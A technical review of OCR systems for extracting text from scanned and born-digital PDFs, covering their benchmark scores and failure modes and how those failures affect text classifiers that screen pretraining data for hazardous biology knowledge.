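| olmOCR 2 | October 2025 | Whole page | 7 billion |
| DeepSeek-OCR | October 2025 | Whole page | 3 billion, about 570 million in use at a time |
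| PaddleOCR-VL | October 2025 | Blocks first | 0.9 billion |
| dots.mocr | March 2026 | Whole page | 3 billion |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | April 2026 | Blocks first | 1.2 billion |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | September 2026 | Blocks first | 0.8 billion |
| OvisOCR3 | October 2026 | Whole page | 0.8 billion |

For the systems that find blocks first, the table counts only the vision-language model.

### Deciding which files need OCR

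Hugging Face combined cheap and expensive methods to build FinePDFs, its corpus of PDFs from the web. It thought whole-page OCR gave the best text but couldn't afford to run it on every file. So it used a small classifier to send each PDF either to Docling, which read the text layer on ordinary processors, or to RolmOCR, a whole-page model from Reducto AI that needs graphics processors.

The team tried three rule-based detectors and wasn't satisfied with the results. It then trained the classifier on the hand-labelled PDFs with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The classifier uses features from eight randomly chosen pages and some facts about the whole file. The team left out the share of a page covered by images, which Docling uses as a feature, because calculating it for every file took too long.

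The team tested the classifier on a fifth of the labelled files, which they had kept out of training. It achieved an F1 score of 0.71 at finding PDFs that needed OCR, while MinerU's detector scored 0.67. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. The difference is uncertain because the test set had only about 324 files. If about 45 of them needed OCR, the same proportion as in the full set, a handful of decisions could account for the gap.

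At a score of 0.71, the classifier would miss 29% of the files that needed OCR if precision and recall were equal. Hugging Face tuned it to favour catching scans, which should lower that share.

If the classifier wrongly sends a scan to the text-layer path, OCR never runs, and the transcript is either empty or whatever old text the file contains. This is most serious on the pixel route, where the model still trains on the page image.

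Sending a born-digital file to OCR is a less serious mistake for screening. It wastes computation and may introduce errors into correct text, but the hazard classifier still gets most of the words.

Making one decision for a whole file also causes problems when only some pages are scans. Suppose a 200-page born-digital report has a ten-page scanned appendix. A random sample of eight pages would miss the appendix about 66% of the time. Even if the sample included one scanned page, the other seven would suggest that the file didn't need OCR. Docling's full pipeline would handle this report better because it runs OCR wherever it finds an image that needs reading, but Hugging Face turned most of that pipeline off to save time.

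### What cleaning removes

After extraction, Hugging Face removed text that it considered useless for training. Some of that text could matter to a hazard classifier.

**Labels inside figures.** Docling's output included text from charts and other pictures, often as stray letters, axis values and isolated numbers. Hugging Face removed a picture's text if less than 80% of its characters were letters. In the laboratory safety manual from earlier, this rule would keep the label "Emergency eyewash", which is 94% letters, counting the space, but remove "Store below 25 °C", which is only 65%. Such a rule tends to remove quantities, temperatures and times, which are often the most specific information in a technical diagram. Hugging Face tried several thresholds and found little difference in the quality of the models it trained.

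Many tables extracted through the text-layer path had misaligned columns or missing headers. Test models did best when Hugging Face removed every table, but few of the tests involved tables, so the team kept the tables and cleaned up only the broken ones.

**Headers and footers.** Hugging Face removed page numbers and any text that repeated at the top or bottom of enough pages. olmOCR 2 leaves out headers and footers while it transcribes, because some of its training tests rewarded it for omitting them. Most of this text is unimportant, but a running header can name the subject of a chapter. If a page of the safety manual mentions "eyewash" in the text and "fume hood" only in the header, removing the header leaves one blocklist match, and a classifier that requires two matches will no longer screen the page.

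**Text from OCR errors.** Hugging Face added a check that stopped RolmOCR when it began repeating lines, words or characters. The team also found that on some blank or purely graphic pages, about 0.1% of the total, RolmOCR wrote fluent paragraphs that always began with "The". They collected the pages whose transcripts began that way, used another vision-language model to check them for text, and dropped those that had none.

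Other steps removed whole documents, such as English spam PDFs that imitate free books.

OCR models can also leave out text in pictures before any cleaning starts. Under its standard instruction for converting a page, OvisOCR3 replaces each chart or picture with a tag that gives only its position. If a page includes a screenshot of a manual and the model treats it as a picture, the transcript contains none of the screenshot's words. OvisOCR3 also has a plain OCR instruction for extracting all the readable text in an image. That would suit screening better, though its output lacks the neat headings and tables that developers want for training text.

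A developer using the text route can safely run the hazard classifier on the cleaned transcript. On the pixel route, the page image still shows any words that cleaning removed, so the classifier should get the fullest transcript available, before any cleaning.

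## How recognition errors are measured and what goes wrong

The best open OCR models now read about 97% or 98% of characters correctly in old printed books in Latin script. They do much worse on handwriting, and many skip charts or lose rows from long tables. Average scores also hide failures that matter a lot for screening, such as a missing or invented paragraph.

### Edit distance and character error rate

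The number of corrections in the character error rate is an edit distance, also called a Levenshtein distance: the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another. Suppose a line in the laboratory safety manual reads:

> Rinse your eyes for 15 minutes

and the OCR software writes:

> Rinse your eyes for 75 rninutes

Correcting "7" to "1" takes one substitution, and correcting "rn" to "m" takes one substitution and one deletion, so the edit distance is 3. The line has 30 characters including spaces, so the character error rate is 10%.

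All edits count equally, regardless of how much they change the meaning. The wrong digit changes the instruction from 15 minutes to 75, but counts as only one of the three edits. The other two turn "minutes" into "rninutes", which a person can still read but a blocklist lookup can't match.

The error rate can exceed 100%, because a model can write more text than the page contains. If a page contains only "page 14" and the model invents a 700-character paragraph, the error rate is roughly 10,000%. Edit distance also depends on order. If the software transcribes two columns perfectly but puts the right-hand one first, most of the page can count as wrong even though every word is there.

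### What Nougat's scores include

Results for Nougat, Meta's 2023 model for scientific papers, show how much of an edit distance can come from causes other than misreading. Blecher and colleagues compared the model's output on arXiv pages with text made from the papers' LaTeX source. They divided each edit distance by the number of characters, so a score of 0.071 means about seven edits per 100 characters.

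| Text compared with the LaTeX source | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|
| Nougat, all content | 0.071 |
| Nougat, plain text | 0.058 |
| Nougat, mathematics | 0.128 |
| Nougat, tables | 0.211 |
| The PDF's own text layer, all content | 0.255 |

LaTeX offers several ways to write the same formula, so an equation that looks identical on the page can still add to the edit distance. Blecher and colleagues attribute most of the differences in plain text to ambiguous formatting and to missing words around formulas within a sentence. The reference text also had errors, because the method that split each paper into pages sometimes cut off the last words of a page or included text from the previous one.

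The text layer did worst, although it needs no character recognition. These were born-digital papers, so the stored letters came straight from the typesetting software. The high distance of 0.255 presumably reflects differences in how the text layer represents formulas, headings and tables. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the letters were wrong, and a hazard classifier might still be able to use most of the text.

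### Tests that count passes

olmOCR-Bench, a widely used English-language benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, replaces edit distance with pass-or-fail tests. It has 7,010 tests on 1,403 pages, according to Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*. The tests make the same kinds of checks as those in olmOCR 2's training, such as whether a phrase appears in the transcript.

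Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, give two reasons for this design. First, some pages have more than one correct transcript, because a figure caption can reasonably go before or after the passage it interrupts. Edit distance penalises one of these choices heavily, while a test that checks only the order of the main sentences accepts both. Edit distance can also give partial credit for a serious mistake, such as putting the caption in the middle of the passage. Second, small differences in code don't always matter. The tests compare formulas as displayed, so a model can pass with LaTeX code quite unlike the reference.

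With about five tests per page, most of the text goes unchecked. *Falcon Perception* (2026) points out that the tests don't measure the quality of the full output. A model could skip a paragraph that no test covers and lose no points.

A pass rate can be much lower than character accuracy because the tests for phrases require an exact match, so one wrong letter fails the whole phrase. If a transcript has a 1% character error rate and the errors fall at random, a 60-character phrase has no errors only about 55% of the time (0.99^60). A model that passes half its tests on old scans may therefore have read nearly all the letters correctly.

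The table shows the percentage of tests that each system passed. The figures for Chandra OCR 2, a 2026 model, come from Codesota's score-tracking page *olmOCR-Bench*, and the others come from Poznanski and colleagues.

| System | Old scans | Tables | Multiple columns | Long passages of tiny text | Headers and footers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral OCR API | 29.3 | 60.6 | 71.3 | 77.1 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
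| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 40.9 | 86.8 | 81.9 | 93.0 | 32.1 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 33.3 | 80.2 | 66.4 | 79.4 | 96.1 | 75.7 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 37.8 | 84.1 | 79.9 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| olmOCR 2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 96.1 | 82.4 |
| Chandra OCR 2 | 49.8 | 89.9 | 83.5 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 85.9 |

The overall score is an average that also includes three categories missing from the table: arXiv mathematics, old scans of mathematics, and basic checks for repeated text and characters from the wrong script. The highest overall score on Codesota is 87.6, for Infinity-Parser2-Pro. Scores on old scans have improved since early 2025 but are still by far the lowest of any category, and old scans are the pages for which a developer most needs OCR.

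Scores in the headers and footers column can mislead, because a model passes those tests by leaving the text out. Nanonets-OCR2-3B has the lowest overall score in the table, apparently because it keeps most headers and footers. Without that category, it would average 74.8, ahead of DeepSeek-OCR at 72.8 and Mistral's system at 68.9. A developer who wants the fullest transcript for screening could reasonably prefer Nanonets-OCR2-3B to the other two.

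These pages are also harder than average. In *The olmOCR Project*, Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026) describe the benchmark as a set of challenging PDFs. They have also run olmOCR on more than 100 million PDFs to make training data for Olmo 3, the institute's language model. We can't tell from the pass rates how many errors went into that data.

### OmniDocBench

OmniDocBench, the other common benchmark, does use edit distance. It combines three measures into a score out of 100, with a formula that *RTPrune* (2026) sets out:

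$$\text{Overall} = \frac{(1 - \text{text edit distance}) \times 100 + \text{table TEDS} + \text{formula CDM}}{3}$$

TEDS compares the structure and contents of each table with the correct version, and CDM measures how well the model recognised the formulas. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The benchmark matches each block of the transcript with the corresponding block of the page before comparing the characters. Text in the wrong order therefore affects a separate reading-order score, which doesn't count towards the overall score.

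Tables and formulas make up two-thirds of the overall score, which can mislead a developer who mainly cares about words. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) reports overall scores of 88.41 for dots.ocr and 81.79 for olmOCR. Tables account for about 6.0 points of that difference and plain text for only 1.6, with edit distances of 0.048 for dots.ocr and 0.096 for olmOCR. olmOCR's better formula score narrows the difference by about 0.9.

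In March 2026, Wizwand's *Full-page Document Parsing on OmniDocBench* listed PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 as the highest scorer, with 94.37. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 86.56 with a text edit distance of about 0.06. DeepSeek's second OCR model scored only about a point higher overall (87.66), but had a lower text edit distance of about 0.04.

### Old printed books

The most useful recent figures for scans come from FineBooks, a Hugging Face and EleutherAI project to reprocess public-domain books with current OCR models. Many libraries scanned their books years ago and still offer the text that older software produced.

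*FineBooks*, by Majstorovic and van Strien, reports results for 14 open models on 2,165 pages from six natural-history volumes of the 18th and 19th centuries, in English, German, French and Latin. Experts had transcribed the pages by hand for a European digitisation programme, long before today's models existed. The best model, dots.mocr, read 97.6% of characters correctly, which would leave about 48 errors on a page of 2,000 characters. Several other models came close.

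Majstorovic and van Strien conclude that current models are generally good enough to improve the text in large open training corpora, but not for scholarly editions. This is encouraging for screening, because a hazard classifier also depends more on the general content of a page than on its exact spelling.

But six books are a small sample, so FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* gives wide confidence intervals and warns that differences between models with overlapping intervals are within noise. All six books use ordinary roman type. The test leaves out Fraktur (the old German blackletter), handwriting, non-Latin scripts and complicated pages such as newspapers.

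The ranking of models can also change with the material. *ocr-bench*, a tool that compares OCR models on a user's own documents, ranked GLM-OCR second on a library's catalogue cards but first on pages from a 1771 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. dots.ocr came third on the cards and fifth on the encyclopaedia pages. A developer with millions of scanned manuals would learn more from testing models on a few hundred transcribed pages of those manuals than from any public ranking.

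### Handwriting, other languages, slides and screenshots

Handwriting is much harder to recognize than print. *Churro* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on historical documents. It scored 82.3% on printed pages and 70.1% on handwritten ones. Every other model in the comparison, open or commercial, scored at least 6.5 points lower on the handwriting. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a transcript that scores around 70% could easily miss terms on a blocklist.

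Churro's score on printed pages is also well below the 97.6% in FineBooks. The two tests use different pages, and possibly different ways of scoring, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder any one script or language is. But it suggests that the FineBooks result won't hold for all old print.

English benchmarks may also overstate how well systems read other languages. Rangapur and colleagues found that nine systems passed between 50.9% and 72.1% of tests on 721 difficult French pages, which included forms, graphics and long tables. olmOCR 2 passed 56.9%. French uses the Latin alphabet, so unfamiliar letters can't explain many of the failures, and difficult layouts probably explain more. Results vary even more for non-Latin scripts. Nougat failed on them completely, while PaddleOCR-VL and other recent models were trained on many of them.

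olmOCR-Bench has no separate category for slides or screenshots, even though they are among the most likely places to find text that exists only as pixels. The letters should be fairly easy to recognize because software drew them cleanly. The greater risk is that a model treats part of a slide as a picture and doesn't transcribe it.

A system can read paragraphs very well and still leave out most of the information in a chart. Results on ParseBench, a set of pages from business and government documents, give some idea of this risk. Rangapur and colleagues report that their own model, OCRia-1, scored 0.85 out of 1 on charts, while the next-best system scored 0.66 and some scored close to zero. On ordinary text, the best of the other systems matched OCRia-1 at 0.90.

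### Misread characters

Misread characters are the most familiar error, and usually come from similar shapes or poor print. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) gives a sample with a 4% character error rate in which "picture" became "pi&ure", probably because old printers joined the "c" and "t". A person can follow the passage with little trouble.

Symbols and numbers are harder to recover, because the surrounding words give few clues. *What new OCR tools can offer BHL*, a post on the Biodiversity Heritage Library's forum, shows a list of specimens in which the old software turned the symbols for male and female into digits. An entry for three females came out as "3 22". Nothing in the transcript marks this as a mistake, so a reader could take 22 for a real quantity. On one scanned textbook page, Nougat read a barely legible exponent *n* as an asterisk.

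Older OCR programs tend to produce nonsense when they fail, which is easy to spot. A vision-language model is more likely to write a real word that fits the sentence, which helps if the guess is right. A wrong guess will get past both a spelling check and a person reading the transcript without the image.

Hugging Face tried to estimate the quality of extracted text across FinePDFs. It had a large language model grade samples from 0 to 3, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Samples with any garbled text got a 0, those with minor formatting problems got a 2, and clean ones got a 3. Requiring a minimum score of 2.5 would have removed 64.2% of the documents.

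That figure overstates the recognition errors, because the grades also counted stray spaces and broken tables, and most of the documents came from the text layer, not from OCR. Small models trained on the higher-scoring documents did hardly any better than models trained without the filter. The grader saw only the text, so it would also miss some of the worst errors, such as a fluent invented paragraph or a page with half its content missing.

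### Scrambled reading order

A transcript can contain every word on the page but in the wrong order, for example when software reads straight across two columns. Sidebars, footnotes and captions can cause the same problem.

Recent systems still make such mistakes. DeepSeek-OCR failed about a third of the olmOCR-Bench tests on pages with multiple columns, and olmOCR 2 failed about a sixth, though some of those failures could have other causes. OmniDocBench measures reading order separately, and on that measure *Unlimited OCR Works* reports an edit distance of 0.053 for dots.ocr and 0.121 for olmOCR.

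Word order doesn't affect matching against a blocklist of single words, but it matters for matching phrases and for a classifier that depends on the meaning of a passage.

### Skipped text

When a system reads text from pixels, skipped text is the most serious failure for screening. It is also hard to notice, since the remaining transcript may read well.

Recognition errors most often affect tables and charts. Rangapur and colleagues report that compact OCR models often cut long tables short or lose rows, and that most describe or skip charts instead of writing out the data.

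One cause is a limit on length. Nougat can write at most 4,096 tokens per page, and Hugging Face gave RolmOCR a limit of 8,192. To train OCRia-1, Rangapur and colleagues generated tables of 5,000 to 12,000 tokens, so the longest would exceed both limits. OCRia-1 has a limit of 20,480 tokens, including those for the page image.

For born-digital pages, a developer can check the transcript for missing text by comparing it with the text layer, as Rangapur and colleagues did when they prepared their training data. Scans have no reliable text layer, so they had a large vision-language model do an additional round of checks on every scanned page, and people reviewed the pages it couldn't correct. That is feasible for about 100,000 training pages but would be expensive for hundreds of millions of files.

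Comparing the length of the transcript with the amount of ink on the page would take less work, though none of these teams tested this check for screening. A three-line transcript of a dense page is probably missing text. The check wouldn't catch one missing paragraph among ten.

### Repetition loops

Nougat got stuck in a repetition loop on 1.5% of its test pages, and more often on documents unlike its training data. The text before the loop may be correct, but the rest of the page is missing.

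On one page from an old textbook, Nougat began repeating sentences after it wrote a comma in place of a full stop. The mistake made the text so far slightly unusual, and each repeated sentence then made another repetition more likely. Training Nougat with random wrong tokens reduced failed conversions of unfamiliar documents by 32%.

Software can catch exact repetition by comparing lines, but some loops are less regular. Nougat sometimes alternated between two sentences while changing a few words, and in reference lists it could number its own repetitions. Blecher and colleagues therefore looked at the model's scores for its chosen tokens, which vary in ordinary text but settle into a steady pattern during a loop. They calculated the variance of these scores over a moving window of 15 tokens, then measured how much that variance changed from each point to the end of the page. If the result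 fell below 6.75 and stayed there, they classified the page as a loop.

olmOCR 2 retries the page with a different temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Low temperatures give more accurate transcripts but more loops. The software starts at 0.1 and raises the temperature each time the model fails to finish, up to 0.8. Adding this to the first version of olmOCR, which always used 0.8, raised its olmOCR-Bench score from 68.2 to 72.8.

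Loops are among the easier failures to manage because they are obvious. A pipeline can flag the page and send it to another model. If it only cut off the repeated lines, the transcript would look complete when it isn't.

### Hallucinated text

RolmOCR invented text on some blank or graphic pages. For one page that contained only decorative handwriting, it wrote three fluent but unrelated paragraphs about how a network of connections represents society.

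Hugging Face found hallucinated text on 0.1% of pages by searching for transcripts that began with "The", so the true rate is probably higher. It also warns that whole-page models can invent names, tables or entire pages in ways that are hard to detect, and a search for one opening word would miss most of those.

Gaps in the training data can cause a model to hallucinate text. A bug had removed every blank page from the data for the first olmOCR model, so it never learned to output nothing and invented text when given a blank page. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its overall olmOCR-Bench score stayed at 78.5, so a developer can't rely on that score to detect this kind of hallucination.

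FineBooks reports the error rate on near-empty pages separately for the same reason. According to its leaderboard, a model can transcribe full pages well and still produce runaway hallucinations on sparse ones.

Models also invent smaller details on ordinary pages. Nougat sometimes made up or skipped section numbers because it processed each page separately, without access to the previous page's numbering.

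Invented text mostly causes false alarms in screening, since it could lead a filter to remove a harmless page. It is more harmful when it replaces real content, because a plausible paragraph in place of a blurred one hides that the model couldn't read the original.

### Modernised spelling

Old books contain letters that modern printing has dropped. The best known is the long s (ſ), which looks like an "f" without the full crossbar. Majstorovic and van Strien found that OCR models often replace it with an ordinary "s" and split joined letters into separate ones. The transcript contains no sign of these changes.

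FineBooks scores each transcript in two ways to allow for this. Diplomatic scoring requires the letters as printed, while reading scoring accepts the modern form. One line in the test, from a Latin book of 1708, reads "clara intra Philoſophiæ Thalamos admiſsâ luce". A model that writes "s" for both instances of the long s (ſ) makes two errors in 45 characters (4.4%) under diplomatic scoring and none under reading scoring. The 97.6% for dots.mocr is a reading score.

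Nougat makes a similar change in other European languages, where it replaces special characters with the nearest letter it can output. Historians and linguists may need the original forms. Modernisation is the one common error that may help screening, because a blocklist of modern English terms would usually match more words afterwards.

### Files that fail altogether

Sometimes the software produces no usable transcript. Hugging Face sent 368.8 million files to OCR for FinePDFs and got usable transcripts for 318.2 million, a loss of 14%. The loss on the text-layer path was only about 1%.

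The comparison isn't quite fair to OCR, because the two groups contained different files. Hugging Face's labelled sample suggests that the OCR group had a larger share of the big files that Common Crawl had originally cut short, and very large files may be more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to reading. Still, a 14% loss is far higher than the rates of loops or of the hallucinations Hugging Face could count.

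It is also the easiest loss to see, because the pipeline lists the files that failed. On the text route, those files drop out of the corpus. On the pixel route, a file that the OCR software can't process may still display normally and enter training as images, so the developer needs a rule that holds back any page without a transcript until another system has read it.

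## How text hazard classifiers judge a document

Filtering training data with text classifiers can remove much of a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject with little effect on its other abilities. The best-documented experiments used web pages and scientific papers, most of them short. A scanned manual can have hundreds of pages and hazardous material on only one, so a developer who screens PDFs has to decide how much text to score at once and how much to remove.

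### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter to find "biothreat proxy knowledge", biology that is close to weapons-relevant knowledge but fairly harmless in itself. They took their examples from the datasets behind WMDP, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge. The datasets contain 24,453 papers on proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

The team built the blocklist by running Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, on 15,231 of the proxy papers to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then used the model to check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in proxy papers, which left 6,178 terms.

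Documents with fewer than two of these terms skipped the classifier. They made up 91.58% of the documents for the main training phase and 90.64% of those for annealing, a shorter final phase with more specialised text. In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents, but its precision was only 58% and fell to 44% when the test included ordinary web documents.

The second stage was meant to reduce these false alarms. It used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that can process 8,192 tokens at a time. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text contained proxy knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team added web documents labelled by Llama and used a smaller Llama model to rewrite papers as articles, exams and lecture transcripts. None of these closely resembles slide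 text, which is often a series of fragments.

The filter removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, a probability of just over 1%. This low threshold favours recall over precision.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the main training documents the same way but used the classifier on the annealing documents, and removed 4.96% of them.

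### What filtering did to the models

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them for annealing. The models that used filtered data were trained on the same number of tokens as the model that used unfiltered data.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left a harder set of 868. They also used a "cloze" version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

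| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores on the cloze test to roughly chance. They still scored above chance on multiple choice, perhaps partly because comparing the options gives some clues.

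The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the proxy papers. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker would find it harder to get good training text than computing power. Filtering also didn't stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

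These results apply to factual knowledge. The team found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the training data, because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult. A random sample of removed documents included a report on oil prices, an article about a basketball tournament cancelled during the pandemic and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The filter probably removed many harmless documents, though this did little damage to the general test scores.

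### Whether the filter had seen text from PDFs

It isn't clear whether the classifier was trained on text extracted from PDFs. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gives PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as the source of its biology collections but doesn't describe how the text was extracted. PubMed's full-text archive offers many papers in a structured text format, so the researchers may not have needed the PDFs.

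The filter processed text from PDFs when it screened the annealing data. Most of the documents it removed from that data came from peS2o, a collection of scientific papers and abstracts based on a larger corpus called S2ORC. *S2ORC* (2019) reports that the corpus's builders processed both PDFs and LaTeX source files. For full papers, peS2o keeps the headings and paragraphs but drops figures and tables, so neither the filter nor the model received any text from the figures or tables.

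This was still an easier task than screening scanned manuals. Most of the papers were probably born-digital, and the peS2o documents in the annealing data average only about 370 tokens, roughly the length of an abstract. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the filter would handle a long OCR transcript.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding the weapons information they wanted to remove. The method that used the least compute searched for names on a list, and the one that used the most asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag violations of a set of written rules. Another method used a much smaller language model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

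The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents, and a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. Claude with written rules had the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. The team used the small model on the whole corpus because running Claude on it would have cost too much.

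The ranking changed when Chen and colleagues trained models on the filtered data. Using Claude to check the small model's decisions didn't reduce hazardous knowledge, and scores on the hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the generated ones. OCR transcripts are likely to differ even more, so a developer should test a hazard classifier on transcripts of real pages before relying on it.

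The small model worked better alone. At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points), removing a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Filtering caused no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities.

This effect is smaller than the one O'Brien's team found, but the experiments used different models, test versions and ranges of subjects, so the scores don't show which filter was better.

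### Filtering single tokens

A document can be harmless apart from a few sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Their classifier labels each token as medical or not. One version leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaces them with a placeholder, which keeps them out of the model's input.

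One study trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering between 3% and 50% of tokens. Token filtering could make a model as bad at predicting medical text as removing whole documents did, while harming its predictions of biology text less.

Token filtering and document filtering both had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as one trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams.

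Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared the two methods by counting how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed in further training before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested document filtering combined with suppression, which adds an extra step after every 50th training step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

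| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

Token filtering lasted longer than document filtering at every size, but at most about twice as long. The largest comparison also filtered 20% of tokens, instead of the 15% used in the others, which worsened the model's predictions of general text. Suppression made a much bigger difference. It needs hazardous examples to train against, which gives developers another reason to keep the hazardous documents that a filter finds.

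All of these numbers are small. At the average length of the papers that O'Brien's team used in their attacks, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. Their filtered models withstood 300 million tokens. The choice of measure probably explains much of the gap, because a model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning enough facts to answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that filtered knowledge is always hard to restore.

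### How much to remove

All the document filters above remove the whole document if they judge it hazardous. This is reasonable for short documents like web pages. The documents in O'Brien's main training phase averaged about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two printed pages. But the same rule could discard 199 harmless pages of a 200-page manual because of one hazardous page.

Most OCR models transcribe each page separately, which would make it easy to remove single pages, but instructions often continue from one page to the next, and checking pages separately can miss them. Suppose the laboratory safety manual from earlier mentions "fume hood" on page 14 and "eyewash" on page 15. A blocklist applied to each page finds only one term on each, so neither page is sent to the classifier, while a check of the whole document finds both terms.

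A developer can avoid this by scoring more text than the filter will remove. For example, the classifier could score each page together with the pages before and after it, and the developer could remove only the pages that contribute to a high score. Removing the whole document would make sense if many of its pages score highly, because the rest probably cover the same subject.

Classifiers can also judge units smaller than a document, such as sentences. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps hazardous sentences in the text but puts a special marker before each one during further training. The aim is for the model to keep its knowledge of the subject but refuse dangerous questions about it. Unlike filtering, this wouldn't suit a developer who wants the model never to learn the material.

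On the pixel route, the developer has to remove the page image as well as the transcript, so each transcript needs a record of the file and page it came from. The same page may appear elsewhere in the corpus, as extracted text, as a picture on a website or in a second copy of the PDF. The record should help the developer find and remove these copies too.

Filtering part of a page image is harder. Systems such as Docling and PaddleOCR-VL first locate each block of text on the page, so a developer could paint over a hazardous paragraph or leave its image patches out of the training targets. The filtering experiments described here used only text, so they don't show how well this would work. A diagram beside the paragraph might contain the same information. Until someone tests partial removal, it is safer to drop the whole page image.

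### Long documents

PDFs are much longer than web pages. The median document in Hugging Face's FinePDFs has about 5,300 characters, roughly twice the median in the other collections Hugging Face examined. The difference is greater among the longest documents. One PDF in twenty has more than about 68,000 characters, compared with a threshold of 11,000 to 13,000 for the longest twentieth of the other collections.

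Hugging Face trained classifiers to judge the quality of these documents, for example to find educational material or spam. The classifiers were based on ModernBERT-Large, the same model that O'Brien's team used. Each classifier scored only the first 2,048 tokens of documents with up to 10,000 characters. For longer documents, it also scored the last 2,048 tokens, and Hugging Face kept the higher score.

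English text has about four characters per token, so these two samples cover about 16,400 characters. For a document of 68,000 characters, the unread share is:

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 2{,}048 \times 4}{68{,}000} \approx 76\%$$

The longest twentieth of the files have at least 68,000 characters each, and the classifiers leave around three-quarters or more of each one unread. For a 68,000-character file, the unread share would be 79% at 3.5 characters per token and 73% at 4.5. For a 200-page manual with 400 words per page, it is about 97%.

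If the safety manual had 28 such pages, it would be about 68,000 characters long. The classifier would read a little over three pages at each end and miss page 14.

A hazard classifier has to read the whole document because hazardous content can be confined to a small part of it. A manual often opens with a title, a preface and a table of contents, and may end with references or an index, while a detailed procedure could be anywhere in between. Reading only the beginning and end is a sensible way to save computation when judging quality, since a spam PDF usually looks like spam from the first page and a textbook is likely to be educational throughout.

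The longest 5% of files in FinePDFs contain at least about 13% of its text. Each has at least 68,000 characters, or about 17,000 tokens, while the average document has about 6,300 tokens. The share is probably far higher than 13%, because many of these files are well above the minimum length.

O'Brien's filter splits long documents into chunks that fit within ModernBERT's limit, scores every chunk, and flags the document if any chunk scores high. A 17,000-token file needs three chunks. Developers using this method should let the chunks overlap. Otherwise, a procedure could be split between two chunks, with too little in either to raise the score.

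Taking the highest page score matters because an average would hide a single hazardous page. If one page in a 100-page manual scores 0.9 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.009, which is below even O'Brien's threshold of 0.0105. Chen's list of names has a similar weakness, because it measures the density of listed names in the whole document, and harmless pages lower that density. Hugging Face averaged page scores to identify a document's language, which works because most documents stay in one language.

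Judging a document by its highest-scoring chunk has the opposite problem, because each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless chunk independently had a 1% chance of scoring too high, a harmless 200-page manual with 15 chunks would have a 14% chance of being flagged. This is another reason to remove only the pages around a high score.

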